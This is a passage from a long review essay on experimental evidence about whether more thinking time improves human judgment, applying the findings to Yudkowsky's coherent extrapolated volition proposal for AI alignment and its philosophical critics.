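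Reflection did lead people to draw more distinctions between cases. Among those told to reflect, 39% rated the two train cases equally, compared with 54% of the others. Those told to reflect also rated pushing or dropping the man as somewhat worse. Their judgments shifted towards moral rules and away from the greater good. A philosopher who thinks that killing someone as a means is worse than killing him as a side effect will call this an improvement, while one who thinks that only the number of deaths matters will call it a mistake. Reasons analysis also made people more sensitive to moral rules, though it left their concern for consequences unchanged. Two results are far from enough to show that reflection generally gives moral rules more weight.

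### Whether people are kinder when they decide quickly

Rand, Greene and Martin Nowak reported in *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (2012), from ten studies using economic games, that people who decide quickly are more generous. In a typical game, four strangers each receive $4 and decide how much to put into a common fund, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally among all four. If everyone contributes all their money, each ends up with $8. If one person keeps her $4 while the others contribute theirs, she ends up with $10 and they end up with $6 each.

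People may cooperate by habit because they meet the same people again in daily life and learn that cooperation benefits them. In an anonymous game played only once, someone who stops to think will notice that keeping the money always earns her more. On this view, more deliberation makes people more selfish, which, if true, challenges the assumption that people's considered wishes are also their kinder ones.

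Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated one of these studies with 3,596 participants in 21 laboratories across 12 countries. Rand helped design the replication. Some participants had to decide within 10 seconds, and the others had to wait at least that long. The hurried group contributed 0.37 percentage points *less* of their money than the group that waited, practically no difference.

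The original study found that hurried people contributed 15 points more, but it counted only people who obeyed the time limit. When Bouwmeester and colleagues did the same, they found a gap of 10 points. In their experiment, 66% of the hurried group missed the deadline, while only 7.5% of the other group answered too soon. Excluding everyone who broke the rules therefore removed the slower two-thirds of the hurried group but few people from the other.

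Excluding people who miss the deadline can create a gap by itself. Suppose a third of people decide quickly and give 70% of their money, while the rest decide slowly and give 50%, whatever the instructions. The hurried and unhurried groups would both give about 57% on average. If the researchers drop the slow people from the hurried group, its average rises to 70%, and the deadline seems to have made people 13 points more generous even though it had no effect.

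Counting everyone avoids this error but may understate a real effect, because most of the hurried group did not answer in time. The share who answered within 10 seconds was only about 27 percentage points higher in the hurried group than in the other group. If the deadline affected generosity only by getting more people to answer in time, a rough estimate of the gap would be about 1.4 points instead of 0.37, still in favour of the people who waited. Noncompliance is therefore unlikely to explain why the study found no large increase in generosity under time pressure.

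Rand's 2016 meta-analysis of 51 studies with 15,850 people, however, found that people cooperated more when they relied on intuition, in games where keeping the money always earns a player the most. It included studies that encouraged intuition by means other than time pressure, and the results varied a lot between studies. For now, it seems that 10 more seconds of thought does not make people noticeably more selfish, though other ways of encouraging intuition might have some effect. People who disagree about how generous one should be to strangers would also disagree about whether any such change was an improvement.

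### Letting people reconsider

Most of these experiments compare groups, so they can't show whether a person would endorse her later answer over her earlier one. The headline study recorded both answers from the same people but did not ask them to compare the two. Some economists have asked people directly, by showing them that their choices conflict and letting them change whichever they like.

Researchers have mostly tested whether reflection makes choices more consistent by studying risky choices, using rules that Good's ideal reasoner would follow. For example, someone who prefers lottery A to lottery B should also prefer a 50% chance of playing A to a 50% chance of playing B. In a 2020 study, Daniel Benjamin, Mark Fontana and Miles Kimball asked 596 Cornell students to choose between imaginary retirement investments, then showed them where their answers broke such rules. On average,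 the students' revised choices were more consistent with nearly all of the rules.

People who are told that their answers conflict may feel that the experimenter wants them to change those answers. Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck partly addressed this problem in a 2022 study. They asked participants which rules they wanted their decisions to follow, then had them choose between lotteries. When a choice broke a rule that a participant had adopted, the participant could change the choice, give up the rule or leave both alone. Many changed their choices to fit the rule, which suggests that they saw the original choices as mistakes.

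This is some of the best evidence that people can improve by their own standards when they reconsider. But rules about lotteries are abstract and hard to object to, and few people feel strongly about them. Moral opinions seem harder to shift. In *Just wrong?*, people outside the West judged scenarios designed to provoke a strong reaction that is hard to defend, then discussed their reasons and judged the scenarios again.

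In one of the experiments, with 181 people, the share who called an act wrong changed by at most about four points in each of the four scenarios. It went from 72% to 76%, from 69% to 68%, and from 64% to 60%, and stayed at 80% in the fourth. In another, with 253 people, the share changed by less than five points in three of the four scenarios. In the remaining one, where people had been most divided at first, the share who called the act wrong fell from 30% to 19%, and the share who found it acceptable rose from 24% to 34%.

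These are net changes, so more people may have switched in both directions than the totals suggest. Still, people in the lottery studies readily gave up a choice that broke a rule they had endorsed, whereas people here mostly kept a moral verdict when they could no longer give reasons for it. They may have been stubborn, or they may have trusted the verdict more than their ability to explain it, which Wilson's research on preferences suggests is sometimes wise.

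### How long to think before giving an opinion

*Not Too Long, Not Too Short* (2024) tried to find the best length of reflection for everyday political opinions. The 100 participants, recruited online, wrote a short comment on whether to adopt a four-day working week. Five groups of 20 had one, two, three, four or five minutes respectively. The submit button appeared only in the last 10 seconds, and the page submitted the comment when time ran out.

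People who had one minute wrote comments with significantly fewer words, fewer separate arguments and a narrower range of perspectives than people who had three, four or five. Four minutes gave the best overall result, and the researchers call it the optimal time. But the number of arguments did not differ significantly between three, four and five minutes, and with about 20 people in each group, a small peak at four minutes could easily be luck. A curve that rises for about three minutes and then levels off fits the results at least as well as one that turns down.

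The time limit also covered reading and typing. The comment had to contain at least 30 words, which takes an average typist most of a minute, so the one-minute group had hardly any time to think. Some of the gain from two more minutes probably came from having time to finish writing.

A second experiment, with 72 people, tested four ways of encouraging people to take longer, including a timer and an alert message. All four made people spend longer on their comments, but none clearly improved the result. Longer reflection may still help with the worst comments. The University of Gothenburg's *hate more common in early reader comments* describes a study of newspaper comment sections in which hateful comments were more common among the early ones. Merely impolite comments were not written any faster than the rest. Because the study did not assign how long people took, angry people may simply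 have been quicker to post.

Word counts and numbers of arguments measure how much people have to say about a question, not how well they judge it. A lawyer can list many arguments for one side without considering which side is right. The four-day-week experiment did not record whether people given five minutes reached different opinions from those given one, or whether they still held those opinions the next day.

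## Thinking over days, weeks and years

People may take weeks to decide on a job offer and years to settle a question of faith, but most experiments on deliberation last seconds or minutes. Most evidence about longer spans comes from studies with other aims. Researchers have asked people the same question weeks apart, given them breaks from hard puzzles, followed forecasters through a two-year tournament, and studied people who can't stop thinking about their troubles. In all of these studies, something other than thinking time, such as forgetting, fresh news or a worsening mood, could have changed people's judgment.

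### Averaging one person's guesses

Someone who answers the same question on two occasions often gives two different answers. If the answer is a number, she can average them. To see why this helps, suppose that each of her guesses misses the truth by a personal bias, b, which is the same every time, plus a random error that averages zero. Call the variance of the random error σ² (the square of its standard deviation). When she averages n guesses, the random errors partly cancel and their variance falls to σ²/n, but the bias doesn't change. So

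expected squared error = b² + σ²/n

The table shows this for b = 3 and σ = 4. The last column shows the result if she instead averages one guess each from different people, whose biases have a typical size of 3 but point in different directions.

| Guesses averaged | One person's guesses | Guesses from different people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 17 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 10.6 | 2.5 |
| No limit | 9 | 0 |

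Her second guess removes 8 units of error, the next eight together remove 6.4, and all later guesses can remove only 1.6. Her error can't fall below 9 because averaging her guesses doesn't remove her bias, much as a lasting tilt limits accuracy in Ratcliff's model. Averaging one guess from each of three people would give an error of 8.3, which is lower than she could reach with unlimited guesses.

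The formula also assumes that the random errors are independent. If she remembers her first guess and stays close to it, her second will repeat most of its error, and averaging will help less.

In 2008 the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler tested this with eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. One group had to make a second, different guess immediately after answering. Another group got the same request three weeks later, without warning. In *Measuring the crowd within again* (2014), Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues repeated the experiment with psychology students in Belgium. The table shows the average squared error in both experiments.

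| Experiment and timing of second guess | People | First guess | Second guess | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vul and Pashler, at once | 255 | 555 | 638 | 508 |
| Vul and Pashler, three weeks later | 173 | 542 | 610 | 447 |
| Steegen and colleagues, at once | 471 | 589 | 615 | 541 |
| Steegen and colleagues, three weeks later | 140 | 517 | 589 | 467 |

The average was more accurate than either guess in all four groups, though the gain was small. A squared error of 555 means a typical miss of about 23.6 percentage points, and 508 means about 22.5.

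It is less clear that waiting between guesses helps. In Vul and Pashler's experiment, averaging the two guesses reduced the error of the first by 95 after a three-week delay and by 47 with no delay. In Steegen and colleagues' Belgian experiment, the reductions were almost equal (50 and 48). Steegen and colleagues found a larger gain after the delay when they compared the average with the second guess, but Vul and Pashler's data showed no significant difference on that comparison. Steegen and colleagues also recruited their two groups separately, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

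The second guesses were worse than the first in every group, including the people who waited three weeks between them. This may be partly because people were told to give a different guess and had to abandon answers they might have kept. Nobody told them that the questions would return, so those who waited three weeks probably spent very little of that time thinking about them. The experiment tested a gap between two short periods of thought, which is very different from three weeks of deliberation.

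### A million guesses at a casino

Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018) studied the same effect with far more data in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*. In the last seven weeks of 2013, 2014 and 2015, a Dutch casino chain invited visitors to guess how many small objects were in a container shaped like a champagne glass. Those who came closest shared €100,000. The three contests drew about 1.2 million guesses, and each year roughly 60,000 people guessed more than once.

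The average of a player's first two guesses was again more accurate than either one. But the researchers estimate that averaging even an unlimited number of guesses from one person would be only about as accurate as averaging one guess each from two people. This is because averaging one person's guesses doesn't remove that person's bias, while a second person's bias often partly cancels the first's. The variance in bias between people was about twice the variance of the random error in each person's guesses.

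Adding people can't remove a bias they all share. The typical guess (a geometric mean, which suits guesses that are sometimes far too high) was 19% too low in 2013, 32% too low in 2014 and 86% too high in 2015.

Averaging a player's guesses reduced the squared error more when the player left more time between them. The reduction was 16% to 18% for two guesses entered together and about 30% for guesses more than five weeks apart. According to van Dolder and van den Assem, the part of a player's error that comes from passing influences halves about every eight days. However, players chose their own delays, and those who waited may have differed from those who didn't. Even endless delays would leave one person's guesses slightly less accurate than the combined guesses of two people.

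Unlike the people in the laboratory experiments, casino players made better second guesses than first ones. They could look at the container again, talk to other visitors and think of a better way to count. The researchers can't tell which of these helped.

Starting afresh seems to matter more than how much time has passed. *Harnessing the wisdom of the inner crowd* (Herzog and Hertwig, 2014) recommends averaging estimates that are "nonredundant", and earlier experiments found larger gains when people based their second guess on different assumptions. Averaging could also help with judgments that depend on accidents, such as the order in which cases are presented. If a philosopher judged the two train cases on many days, varying their order, the effect of order would tend to cancel out. A steady leaning towards moral rules or towards saving the most lives would remain, and someone would still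 have to decide whether that leaning is a bias.

### Breaks from a problem

Averaging only combines answers a person already has. On some problems people struggle to find any answer, and they often report that the solution came to them after they put the problem aside. Psychologists call such a break incubation. The chapter *Review of Experimental Research on Incubation* compares these reports to accounts of ESP and alien abductions, because only careful experiments can show whether a break really helps.

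In a typical experiment, two groups work on a problem for the same total time, but one of them takes a break in the middle. Sio and Ormerod (2009), in *Does incubation enhance problem solving?*, combined 117 studies and found that breaks help on average. The benefit was larger for tasks that require many ideas, such as listing unusual uses for a brick, than for word and visual puzzles that depend on a single insight.

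Breaks helped more when people had worked on the problem for longer beforehand, and less when they spent the break on a demanding task. On word puzzles, an easy task during the break helped more than rest did.

Several explanations fit these patterns. People who have worked for longer may be more stuck on a wrong approach, which a break lets them forget. An easy task during the break might let the mind wander back to the problem, while a demanding one prevents it. This mind wandering would be closer to the unconscious thinking that Dijksterhuis proposed, or it might just be ordinary deliberation in short bursts. Sio and Ormerod conclude that there is more than one kind of incubation effect.

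The link with preparation is the most interesting result for the question of longer deliberation because it suggests that a long effort can help later even when it seems to have failed. But it comes from comparing studies that differed in many ways, so it can't show that the added preparation caused the larger effect. The two groups in a typical experiment also work for equal times, so a benefit from breaks shows that people can use the same thinking time better by dividing it, not that they would gain from thinking for longer in total.

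### Two years of forecasting

Forecasting tournaments come much closer to the serious, extended thinking people do about important questions. From 2011 to 2013, a research agency of the US intelligence community ran a contest in which five university teams predicted world events. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) studied 743 people who took part in both years of their team's project and made at least 30 forecasts each. The 199 questions stayed open for 109 days on average, and participants could change their forecasts at any time until a question closed.

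The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between a forecast and what happened. It runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). Someone who gives a 75% chance to an event that then happens scores 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125. Participants averaged 0.30, compared with 0.53 for someone who treats every outcome as equally likely.

People who spent longer on a question before forecasting tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.30. The correlation with accuracy was stronger, at 0.49, for how often people revised their forecasts. The average time spent on a question is unclear, because the text of the paper gives it as 3.60 minutes while the summary table labels the same figure as seconds.

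The forecasting result largely avoids the problem that made slow answers to reasoning puzzles look worse than quick ones, because it compares people's average performance on many questions, adjusted for each question's difficulty. But people who enjoy world politics may both think longer about it and know more, which could explain part of the link between thinking time and accuracy. When Mellers and colleagues controlled for intelligence, political knowledge, open-mindedness, training, teamwork, updating and the number of questions attempted, the link shrank to 0.13, measured on a comparable scale.

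The organizers randomly assigned only the forecasters' training and working conditions, not how long they spent thinking. Some participants worked in teams of about 15 that shared news and criticized one another's reasoning, and others worked alone. Team members spent longer on each question and were more accurate. In the researchers' own analysis, longer thinking accounts for only about a quarter of the teams' advantage, and even that estimate holds only if nothing else explains the link between thinking time and accuracy.

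The benefits of updating are also hard to attribute to longer thought, because people who return to a question usually have new information. In November 2011 the forecasters had to predict whether Bashar al-Assad would still be president of Syria at the end of January. Anyone who looked again in mid-January knew that he had stayed in office for two more months, and could raise the probability without thinking hard. Given Good's theorem about free evidence, we would expect such revisions to help, but they provide little evidence about the value of going over the same facts again.

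*Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) measured separately how often people changed a forecast, how far they moved it, and how often they confirmed it without changing it. People who moved in small steps were better forecasters. According to a Scientific American article by members of the research team, participants randomly assigned to an hour of training later made smaller, more frequent revisions and were more accurate. This shows that the training improved accuracy, but the frequent revisions may not have been the reason, because training people to reason about probabilities could also improve their first forecasts.

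Two years of practice may also have changed what made someone a good forecaster. The correlation between accuracy and scores on a pattern recognition test fell from 0.22 on the first 50 questions to 0.10 on the last 50. Perhaps sustained effort partly makes up for lower ability. But the forecasters received scores throughout the contest, and people who think about a moral question for two years get no such feedback.

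### When thinking goes in circles

Research on rumination, which is repetitive thought about one's own distress, gives the clearest warning about prolonged thought. Susan Nolen-Hoeksema proposed in 1991 that people who respond to low mood by dwelling on their symptoms and their meaning become more depressed and worse at solving problems, and that people who distract themselves recover faster. *Maladaptive Rumination as a Transdiagnostic Mediator of Vulnerability and Outcome in Psychopathology*, a review of this research, gives the example of someone who keeps asking why she gets depressed when other people don't.

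She cannot answer the question by thinking about it for another evening. Her low mood probably also makes sad memories easier to recall, so each round of thought adds more evidence on the same side. Both features can make longer deliberation harmful under Good's assumptions. She may also count the same failure many times over.

Psychologists often measure the effect on problem solving with a test that describes a personal difficulty, such as a quarrel with a friend, and a happy ending, then asks the participant to fill in the steps between them. A higher score means more steps that would help. *Is Trait Rumination Associated with the Ability to Generate Effective Problem Solving* gave the test to 223 Japanese students and found no link between their scores and how much they ruminate in general. Combining this with earlier findings, the researchers conclude that, among healthy people, the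 harm comes from ruminating during the test. A habit of rumination does not seem to make people permanently worse at solving problems.

What people ruminate about may also matter. *In the here and now* studied people with clinical depression, who were asked to think about the consequences of a problem as either resolved or unresolved. Rumination predicted test performance only when the consequences were unresolved, while depression predicted it in both cases. This shows how hard it is to separate the effect of long, repetitive thinking from that of the illness that comes with it.

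Experiments that induce rumination avoid this difficulty, but they are short. *Rumination and postnatal depression* describes one in which mothers spent five minutes thinking about a current worry or a bad event in their lives. Compared with mothers who thought about something neutral, they had more negative and repetitive thoughts, felt worse, and found their thoughts harder to control. The effect was strongest among those with depression or an anxiety disorder. Inducing rumination is also not entirely reliable. In *Experimental induction of state rumination*, Michel-Kröhler, Wessa and Berti (2023) asked people to concentrate on an unresolved personal goal that still bothered them. Across four experiments with 468 people, the results were mixed, though on balance the method worked.

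These experiments vary what people think about, so they can't show how the effects of rumination change the longer it lasts. Rumination is also only loosely a form of deliberation, since people who ruminate often can't stop. But someone may start by deliberating about whether to leave a marriage and end up ruminating about it without noticing. If so, the risk of harm would grow with time spent thinking, at least on distressing questions.

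### Beyond five minutes

Long thought clearly helps with some problems. The mathematician Andrew Wiles worked for about seven years on Fermat's Last Theorem before he announced a proof in 1993, and then needed another year to repair a gap in it. Like the chess players, he could check each step, and he also read and built on other people's work. His case is famous because he succeeded, while nobody counts the people who spent seven years on a problem and made no progress.

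Experiments that assign thinking time at random could avoid that bias, but they have covered only short periods. The longest one that tested judgment without also giving people new information allowed about five minutes, for writing a comment on the four-day working week. Some students in Nairobi spent more than nine minutes on a question, but the experimenters assigned them a reward and let them choose how long to think. Wilson and Kraft had people analyze their reasons on four occasions, but measured whether their attitudes changed, not whether their judgment improved. Other studies have collected two answers three weeks apart or followed forecasters for two years, but didn't control how much people thought in the meantime.

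Nobody seems to have randomly assigned one group to think about a question for an hour and another for a month, then compared their answers. Nobody seems to have had the same people think through a moral question twice, for weeks each time, to see whether they reach the same conclusion either. Someone who thinks about a question for an hour a day for a year spends more than 4,000 times as long on it as participants in a five-minute experiment, so using such experiments to predict her conclusion is a very long extrapolation.

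There are practical reasons for the gap. People drop out of long studies, and about a quarter of the Belgian students who gave a first guess did not return three weeks later. People's minds also wander, as most participants' did within three minutes in one of the experiments on unconscious thought. Over a month, participants would read, talk to friends and change in other ways, so the experiment would measure the effects of all this as well as the effects of thinking.

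A forecasting tournament would be the easiest place to start testing the effect of longer deliberation. The organizers could ask a random half of the participants to spend an extra hour on each question before answering, with the same news available to everyone, and compare the two halves' accuracy once the outcomes were known.

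## What the evidence implies for extrapolated volition

Extrapolated volition gets much of its appeal from the inference that, if people judge better after more thought, the wishes they would hold after the most thought are the best guide to what they want. This inference goes beyond what the experiments can support. It holds only if judgment keeps improving, or at least never gets permanently worse, over spans far longer than anyone has tested, and only if this is true of questions about values as well as questions of fact.

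Let q(t) be the quality of a person's judgment after an amount t of subjective thinking time, and let T be the longest time available. The inference holds only if

q(T) ≥ q(t) for every shorter t

The inference that a person's wishes are best after the longest deliberation fails if judgment peaks and then declines. It holds under diminishing returns, because judgment that levels off still ends at its best, and it holds despite a temporary dip if judgment recovers. Suppose, using invented figures, that a woman's wishes serve her well 60% of the time as they stand, 75% after a day's thought, 80% after a month's and 70% after a century's. Her wishes after a century are better than her current ones, but worse than those she would have held after a month.

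For most purposes, an AI that acts on extrapolated wishes needs only a weaker premise, that some amount of extra thought improves on people's present wishes, and a rough way to tell how much. Yudkowsky leaves room for this version. In the questions and answers at the end of his essay, he treats how far to extrapolate as adjustable and never tells the AI to go as far as it can. The hard part is finding the point beyond which more thought makes judgments worse on questions that have no agreed answers.

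A still weaker premise is that long deliberation reliably catches bad mistakes, even if it is a poor way to choose among decent options. If this is true, an AI could treat extrapolated wishes mainly as warnings.

### What the experiments leave out

Yudkowsky's "thought faster" also covers thinking smarter, and it is only one of his four conditions. When asked how the extrapolation would work, he describes inserting new knowledge into a person's mind, having her think for a year, and seeing what her opinion would be after fifty years of growing up. He also rules out modelling the person she would become if she made her decisions "alone in a padded cell", because people change partly through one another. Arbital's list of the main directions of extrapolation leaves out speed. It includes more knowledge, more consideration of arguments, and more reflectivity, which means knowing oneself better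 and perhaps having more self-control.

Most participants in the experiments on deliberation sat alone for a few minutes with nothing new to read, much like the person in the padded cell. Their results therefore test the effect of more time, which is only part of one of the conditions in extrapolated volition. They also give some idea of how much the other conditions matter. A short training helped people with trick puzzles far more than a compulsory wait did. Knowing the relevant rule of statistics was associated with a larger gain than being told to reflect, and forecasters did better in teams than alone.

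None of these studies compared a year of thinking with a year of learning, but their results all suggest that learning would help more. If the pattern holds over longer periods, most of the improvement in Yudkowsky's proposal would come from "knew more" and "had grown up farther together", and an extrapolation that only made people think faster would gain little.

Greater intelligence might improve judgment in ways that extra time can't. A person with more working memory could perhaps keep ten features of a college course in mind and weight each correctly, which Wilson and Schooler's students apparently could not do. But a smarter person would still start from the same feelings and first impressions.

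### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky expected extrapolation to go wrong in some cases, so he proposed three measures of how far to trust its results. He called them ad hoc and hoped to replace them with something better.

Spread is how unpredictable an extrapolated wish is. An AI might predict that someone will want a banana tomorrow, or only that she has a 30% chance of wanting one, because that depends on events nobody can forecast. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would reject the banana if she got it and complain if she didn't.

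Distance is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as she is now. At short distance, she would readily agree once she heard it explained. At medium distance, she would need a long education and a lot of argument before the wish looked obvious in hindsight. At long distance, she could not understand it at all. Longer thought usually adds distance, because each conclusion can rest on earlier ones that her present self hasn't reached.

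All three measures reduce the force of an extrapolated wish, but they weaken instructions faster than prohibitions. Yudkowsky gives the example of an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons that nobody alive could follow. He thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. An instruction needs much more agreement behind it because it picks out one narrow future, whereas a prohibition rules out only a small part of what could happen.

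This fits the evidence well, because if very long deliberation has an unknown chance of going wrong, acting mainly on its warnings limits the damage. But the line between a warning and an instruction depends on the wording. "Don't let people die of this disease" and "cure this disease" are the same request, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that even philosophers change their answers when a question about a disease is worded in terms of deaths instead of lives saved. The AI would need a fixed baseline, such as what would happen if it did nothing, and against that baseline both sentences are requests to act.

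When spread and muddle get too high, Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave the question pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way, rather than guess. When people's future decisions are merely hard to predict, it should keep their options open until they decide. Arbital makes a similar distinction. If nearly everyone would object to being killed by a rogue AI but people have no settled view on pizza toppings, the AI should prevent the killing and not interfere with the toppings.

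Yudkowsky changed his mind about part of this within two days of writing it. He came to see the rules on agreement and influence, including the preference for warnings, as features of a world people might choose to live in, which would be in the AI's starting instructions only if they didn't make the programmers' first attempt too hard to correct. He kept the rule that an AI should not force a confident answer when it finds its method inadequate.

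The three measures are good at detecting unstable wishes but not steady bias. A steady bias pushes every prediction the same way, so it creates little spread, and it creates no muddle if the resulting opinions fit together. It may not add much distance either, since people readily accept a conclusion they were already inclined to believe. The women in Wilson's poster study who listed their reasons and chose a humorous poster would probably have agreed at the time with an explanation of their choice. An AI could have caught the error only by predicting that they would be less satisfied a few weeks later. Yudkowsky intends the AI to look for such regret, but it would find none if the bias never wore off.

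### Which failures would survive faster thought

The causes of bad deliberation matter more here than the size of the effects, because some causes come from the limits of the human body and might disappear in an extrapolated mind. The table gives a judgment on each cause. "Evidence" means that experiments lasting minutes support the judgment, and "conjecture" means that nobody has tested it.

| Cause | What experiments found | Would it survive faster thought? | Basis |
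|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Very little, since most experiments were short | Probably not, unless the AI copies tiredness too | Conjecture |
| Forgetting | Five people who judged jams straight after tasting them did better than those who waited | Probably not, if the AI keeps a full record | Conjecture |
| Missing rules or facts | A month's income produced no detectable gain on abstract problems | Yes, if only speed changes | Evidence |
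| Skewed sampling of reasons | Thinking made some opinions more extreme, and listing reasons changed preferences | Probably, and it could get worse | Evidence that it happens, conjecture that it grows |
| Motivated search | Reflection neither widened nor narrowed the partisan gap in belief in true headlines | Probably | Some evidence, mostly conjecture |
| Order effects | Reflection did not reduce them, even in philosophers | Yes, at least for short reflection | Evidence |

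Simulating a person's thinking faster doesn't prevent fatigue. Someone who gets tired after four hours of hard thought would get tired after about 14 milliseconds at a million times normal speed. To avoid this, the AI would have to model a version of her that doesn't tire. That would change her, but in a way almost anybody would welcome.

Removing forgetfulness is less certain to improve judgment. The women in the poster study seem to have recovered their old tastes because the reasons they had given faded from memory. A thinker with perfect memory might hold on to a bad reason for centuries, and someone who remembered every insult in full detail might be harder to talk out of revenge.

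Missing knowledge is the clearest example of a problem that remains despite more time to think. One hour at a million times normal speed provides about 114 years of thinking, but Ratcliff's ceiling on accuracy stays the same however long a person samples the same evidence. A student who doesn't see that the rarity of a disease matters might work it out during those years, though humanity needed many people reading one another's work to develop the rules of probability. It would be simpler to tell her, as the "knew more" condition of extrapolated volition allows.

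Arbital's version of extrapolated volition has the person consider all the arguments. This would help with one-sided recall, because she would no longer depend on which arguments come to mind, but she could still give some of them too much weight. The number of possible arguments also has no limit, so someone has to choose which ones she hears and in what order, and that choice could introduce a new bias.

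Self-knowledge corrects motivated search better than more time does. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred says he wants to kill Steve because Steve hurts people, but an AI that could inspect Fred's mind would find that he hates Steve and made up the reason afterwards. If Fred thought for another year, he might only find better reasons. If the AI extrapolates what would happen as his hatred weakened, it finds that he would be horrified by the plan. In a milder example from Arbital, a person campaigns against green shoes out of what she believes is kindness, but would stop if she saw a printout of her own bitterness.

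Order effects could grow with the number of questions, because a person who tries to stay consistent lets each answer constrain later ones. An AI could test how much the order mattered by modelling the person again with the questions in a different order.

### Minutes in a laboratory, centuries of thought

Defenders of extrapolated volition can fairly reply that experiments in which people think about hypothetical cars for four minutes are weak evidence about what someone would conclude after four centuries with access to every argument ever made. Someone with centuries could learn new methods, notice her own habits of error and design ways around them. Students can't do this in the short time before an experiment lets them submit an answer.

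Yudkowsky's case for long extrapolation rests on moral history. Within living memory, black Americans had to ride at the back of the bus. He wants the AI to look far enough ahead to find practices that seem normal now but will horrify people later. Opinion about slavery changed over centuries, and hardly anyone now thinks the change was a mistake.

But millions of people did the thinking in that history. They learned new facts, argued, organized, fought and eventually gave way to their children. The history is better evidence that learning more and growing up together improve moral judgment than that one mind thinking longer does. The people who call it progress also hold the later view, as any later generation would. Yudkowsky points out that many abolitionists in 1800 would have been disgusted by interracial marriage. He uses this to argue that the past should not have a veto over the future,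 but it also shows that approval by later people can't be the whole test. Arbital agrees that "not every change is an improvement". It counts a change in moral belief as progress if the change comes from learning facts, weighing more arguments or understanding oneself better.

The reply also weakens the case for extrapolation. If experiments lasting minutes are not evidence about centuries of deliberation, then neither are the encouraging results, such as chess players improving on their first ideas. A defender must then rely on arguments about why longer deliberation stops helping. Those arguments are reassuring about fatigue, fairly reassuring about missing knowledge if the AI supplies it, and much less reassuring about biases that a person brings to the question.

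### Whether an idealized self should have the last word

Philosophers discussed similar proposals long before anyone applied them to AI. Henry Sidgwick, John Rawls, Richard Brandt and Peter Railton suggested or defended versions of the view that a person's good is what she would want for herself if she had full information. Critics call this fully informed self an ideal adviser.

Connie Rosati raised two objections in a 1995 paper, which Norlin (1995) summarizes in a review. One is that a person may not care about what her adviser cares about. The adviser needs empathy to understand how it feels to hear a friend list one's faults. If the person has no empathy, the adviser's wishes may not move her, much as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-lover wants her to.

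Rosati's other objection is that there may be no such adviser. Choosing between a life of close attention to others and a life of resolute insensitivity means choosing what kind of person to become, and only a particular kind of person can fully appreciate each life. To appreciate both, an adviser would have to change personality so completely that no stable self remained to prefer one of them.

Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that a fully informed adviser is hard to imagine. He also notes that both objections target *full* information, so they lose their force if the adviser knows only what the person herself is capable of knowing. In Yudkowsky's terms, Norlin's adviser is at short or medium distance. Longer extrapolation moves toward the adviser Rosati criticized, so her objections get stronger as the thinking time grows.

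David Sobel argued in 1994 that a person has many possible idealized selves, because her outlook changes over her life, and that they may give conflicting advice. He also worried that a perfected self might find an ordinary life so inferior that it would advise death. One reader's comment on the Arbital page suggests limiting the improved self to knowledge and skills that the person could have acquired with enough time, so that it would see her as misinformed, not hopeless. To address the conflicting advice, two defenders of extrapolated volition propose extrapolating a person from several starting times and along several paths, then letting the resulting versions vote and bargain. They add that an AI needs only a good estimate of what someone values, while the theories Sobel criticized were trying to define it. Voting is a reasonable way to handle a few dissenting versions, but if the versions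 split evenly, it can't establish what the person values.

The philosopher Valerie Tiberius argued in a 2008 book that living wisely includes knowing when to stop reflecting. Hilary Kornblith argued in 2012 that philosophers expect too much of reflection, because a person who checks her beliefs by reflecting uses the same mind that formed them and may become more confident without becoming more accurate. Kornblith's point applies to any extrapolation that only gives a person more time to reflect, but it applies less to one that adds outside facts and information about her actual motives.

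Joe Carlsmith (2021) described a problem that would remain even if reflection worked well. If a person's values are whatever her idealized self would want, no independent standard can show which way of idealizing her is correct. He imagines a novel that turns altruists into egoists without containing any falsehoods. People who haven't read it may see it as brainwashing, while those who have will think it opened their eyes. He also imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who insists that a world of incomprehensible light patterns is far better than one full of happy puppies. Adding checks doesn't settle the question, because if he requires ten copies of himself to approve every step after a thousand years of thought, he can still ask why he shouldn't require a hundred.

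Carlsmith concludes that a person may choose to follow the advice of her idealized selves but can't hand the choice over to them. He also expects all plausible idealized selves to agree on some things, such as not devoting their resources to eating bricks. This is a good argument for relying on extrapolation to rule out terrible outcomes, even if it can't identify the best one.

The online essay *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* extends the worry about conflicting selves with the example of a hunter-gatherer who wants to be chief but might, in different circumstances, have become a vegetarian mathematician. The essay denies that either set of values is what he "really" wants. One commenter replies that a result that depends on many details is still a result, since an AI could work out the answer for each set of circumstances. A measure of spread records how those answers vary.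 But someone still has to decide which circumstances to include, and leaving out the hunter-gatherer's own would make the mathematician's values look inevitable.

Philosophers and AI theorists also disagree about whether longer thought would bring different *people* together. Yudkowsky expects it to, because some disagreements come from people solving problems badly, which more thinking would fix. *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*, another online essay, predicts the opposite. A fundamentalist Christian, a Marxist and an extreme libertarian may behave much alike from day to day, but each might find the others' ideal universe a kind of hell, and extrapolation concerns ideal universes. The essay recommends finding the wishes that people share now and extrapolating only those. One commenter replies that the AI would have people anticipate the results of their plans, so ideology would count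 only where it affected concrete lives.

The experiments offer little support for the idea that longer deliberation would bring people closer to agreement, though the idea is plausible, since ideals often look different once people see the details. A few minutes of reflection left the partisan gap over true headlines as wide as before. In Tesser's experiments, thinking strengthened people's existing leanings, which would push a divided group further apart.

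### When to stop, what to compare and where to start again

These findings suggest that an extrapolation needs a stopping rule that guards against further deliberation making judgments worse. People usually stop thinking because their time is limited, but an AI that can model a year of thought in seconds doesn't have that reason to stop.

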